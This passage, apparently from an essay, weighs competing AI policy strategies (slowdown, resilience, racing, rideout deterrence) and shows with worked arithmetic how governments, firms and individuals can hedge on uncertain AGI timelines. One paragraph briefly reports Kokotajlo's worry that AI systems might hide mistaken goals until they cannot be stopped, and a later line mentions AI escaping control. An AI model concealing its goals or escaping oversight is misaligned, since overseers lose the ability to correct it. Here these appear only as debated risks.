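The option to slow down is useful only if someone is willing to use it, and *Pacing the Frontier* does not specify when to slow down or who should decide. This vagueness made it easier for competitors to sign the same text. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warns in his comment that "a bad implementation can make things worse". For instance, a monitoring system could help a government spy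 on companies, or reassure everybody while failing to detect the research that matters.

### Resilience without drastic steps

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose government restrictions on who can have powerful AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that policymakers can't settle the question by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past cases, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. Compromise doesn't work well either, because open models and competition make society less dependent on a few companies but would also make a superintelligence harder to contain.

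Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making shocks less likely to do harm and limiting the damage when they do. Most of their proposals are what they call "no regret" policies, such as early-warning systems, better technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, and support for a free press. The term is slightly too strong, because these policies cost money. They put open models and competition among regulators in a separate category. They would pursue these cautiously for now and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

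A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify unusual restrictions on companies. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limits on nuclear weapons were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. Restrictions would therefore bring a delay of a few months, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep extending its control over what companies publish and sell.

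The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because it could help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and online banking came to depend on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather protect the targets of an attack than restrict technology that attackers could use. For example, a government could make biological weapons harder to build by requiring better screening of synthetic biology orders, which works whether or not the attacker had help from an AI.

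Building resilience would burden many more people than restricting a few companies would, because hospitals, schools, power companies and several government agencies would all have to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of coordination and has so far done little. Their policies may also be slow, which would matter more if AI research speeds up next year than if AI spreads over decades.

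Krueger (2026) objects in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that every other kind of resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Resilience works by learning from shocks, so it depends on surviving the first one. Kokotajlo worries in particular about AI systems that realise they have the wrong goals and hide this until nobody can stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix before trusting a system with important decisions. The early loss in the example is nearer to 45 if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and nearer to 90 if Kokotajlo is.

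Being ready to change course is also hard because, although a government can in principle repeal a licensing law, it can't recall a model that millions of people have downloaded. If it decided to slow AI down, it would need the tools that the employees want it to build, so the two proposals are more compatible than their supporters' disagreements suggest.

### Moving fast

Some people want to develop AI faster because of its potential benefits. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million preventable deaths. Astral Codex Ten supports a slowdown, but calls blocking technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets", because it so often leads to avoidable poverty and death.

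This argument is very strong if delay brings no extra safety, but it weakens quickly if delay does. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, even without counting future generations. A year's delay that leads to six million deaths is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent all 60 million deaths each year, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 0.75 points. Kokotajlo thinks a well-used decade would reduce the risk by far more than this. For someone who thinks the total risk is only 0.1%, a year's delay would have to remove more than three-quarters of it, even if AI would prevent only six million deaths a year.

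Supporters of *AI 2040* also dispute that their path is slow. On that path, economies double in size every year during the 2030s, and only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by 2036–37. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo: "We're not exactly de-growthers." But this reply works only if AI would cause explosive growth, which most economists do not expect.

Others want to move fast because they believe the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead over its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider a race driven by this belief a serious danger to the United States itself. A country that thinks its rival is about to gain such a lead has a reason to attack first.

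Their alternative draws on the Cold War, when a country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack had less need to fire them in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller would make America's AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than race or slow down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly treats resilience as part of competing well. This strategy is attractive because it does not depend on knowing when AGI will arrive or on China's agreement. But it assumes that a country can withstand a rival that gets AGI first. Better defences may not be enough if the first-mover advantage is overwhelming, and it hardly matters which country built the AI if it escapes everyone's control.

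### A government, a firm and a person

A government can change the future it is planning for, and its mistakes affect people who had no say in them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from an expert workshop, concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It also lists slow adoption of AI as a risk, because a country that falls behind may decline economically and militarily.

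A government can make a sound decision now by hiring technical staff to check what companies say about their most capable models. Two hundred specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $100 million a year. If AGI comes early, they might give ministers the only warning that doesn't come from a company with a commercial interest. They would still be useful if it comes late, because they could check the AI that hospitals and welfare offices already use. Although Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the AI Futures Project on little else, both groups want governments to have more of this expertise.

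Most firms can't affect when AGI arrives, and they can go bankrupt by preparing for it too early. But they can pay for flexibility when they make long commitments. For example, a company that needs an office for its customer-service staff might choose between a ten-year lease at $1 million a year and a lease it can leave after three years at $1.15 million a year. If the company stays for ten years, the flexible lease costs an extra $1.5 million. If AI takes over the work and the company leaves after three, the flexible lease saves $6.55 million, assuming that nobody would sublet the office. The flexible lease is cheaper on average if the chance of leaving after three years is above about 19%. Even if the company can't estimate that chance, it knows that wrongly choosing the flexible lease would cost it $1.5 million, while wrongly choosing the ten-year lease would cost it $6.55 million.

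Cutting recruitment is harder to undo than ending a lease. A firm that hires no trainees for five years will have no staff with one to five years' experience if it later needs them.

A person usually has only one career and one pension, so she can't hedge as widely as a government can. She should be especially wary of plans that ruin her if a forecast is wrong. If a 30-year-old saves $5,000 a year until she is 65 and earns 4% a year after inflation, she will have about $368,000. If she saves nothing for the first five years because she expects AGI to make money irrelevant, she will have about $280,000, nearly a quarter less. If she does save in those years and AGI makes money irrelevant, she will have given up $25,000 of spending.

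Continuing to save therefore makes sense for most possible arrival dates, especially if she keeps several months' living expenses in an accessible account, since AI might take her job years before it makes housing or food cheap. When choosing a career, she can look for training that provides a usable qualification every year or two. If the job market changes halfway through, she will still have something to show an employer, while a student who leaves a ten-year course in its seventh year may not.
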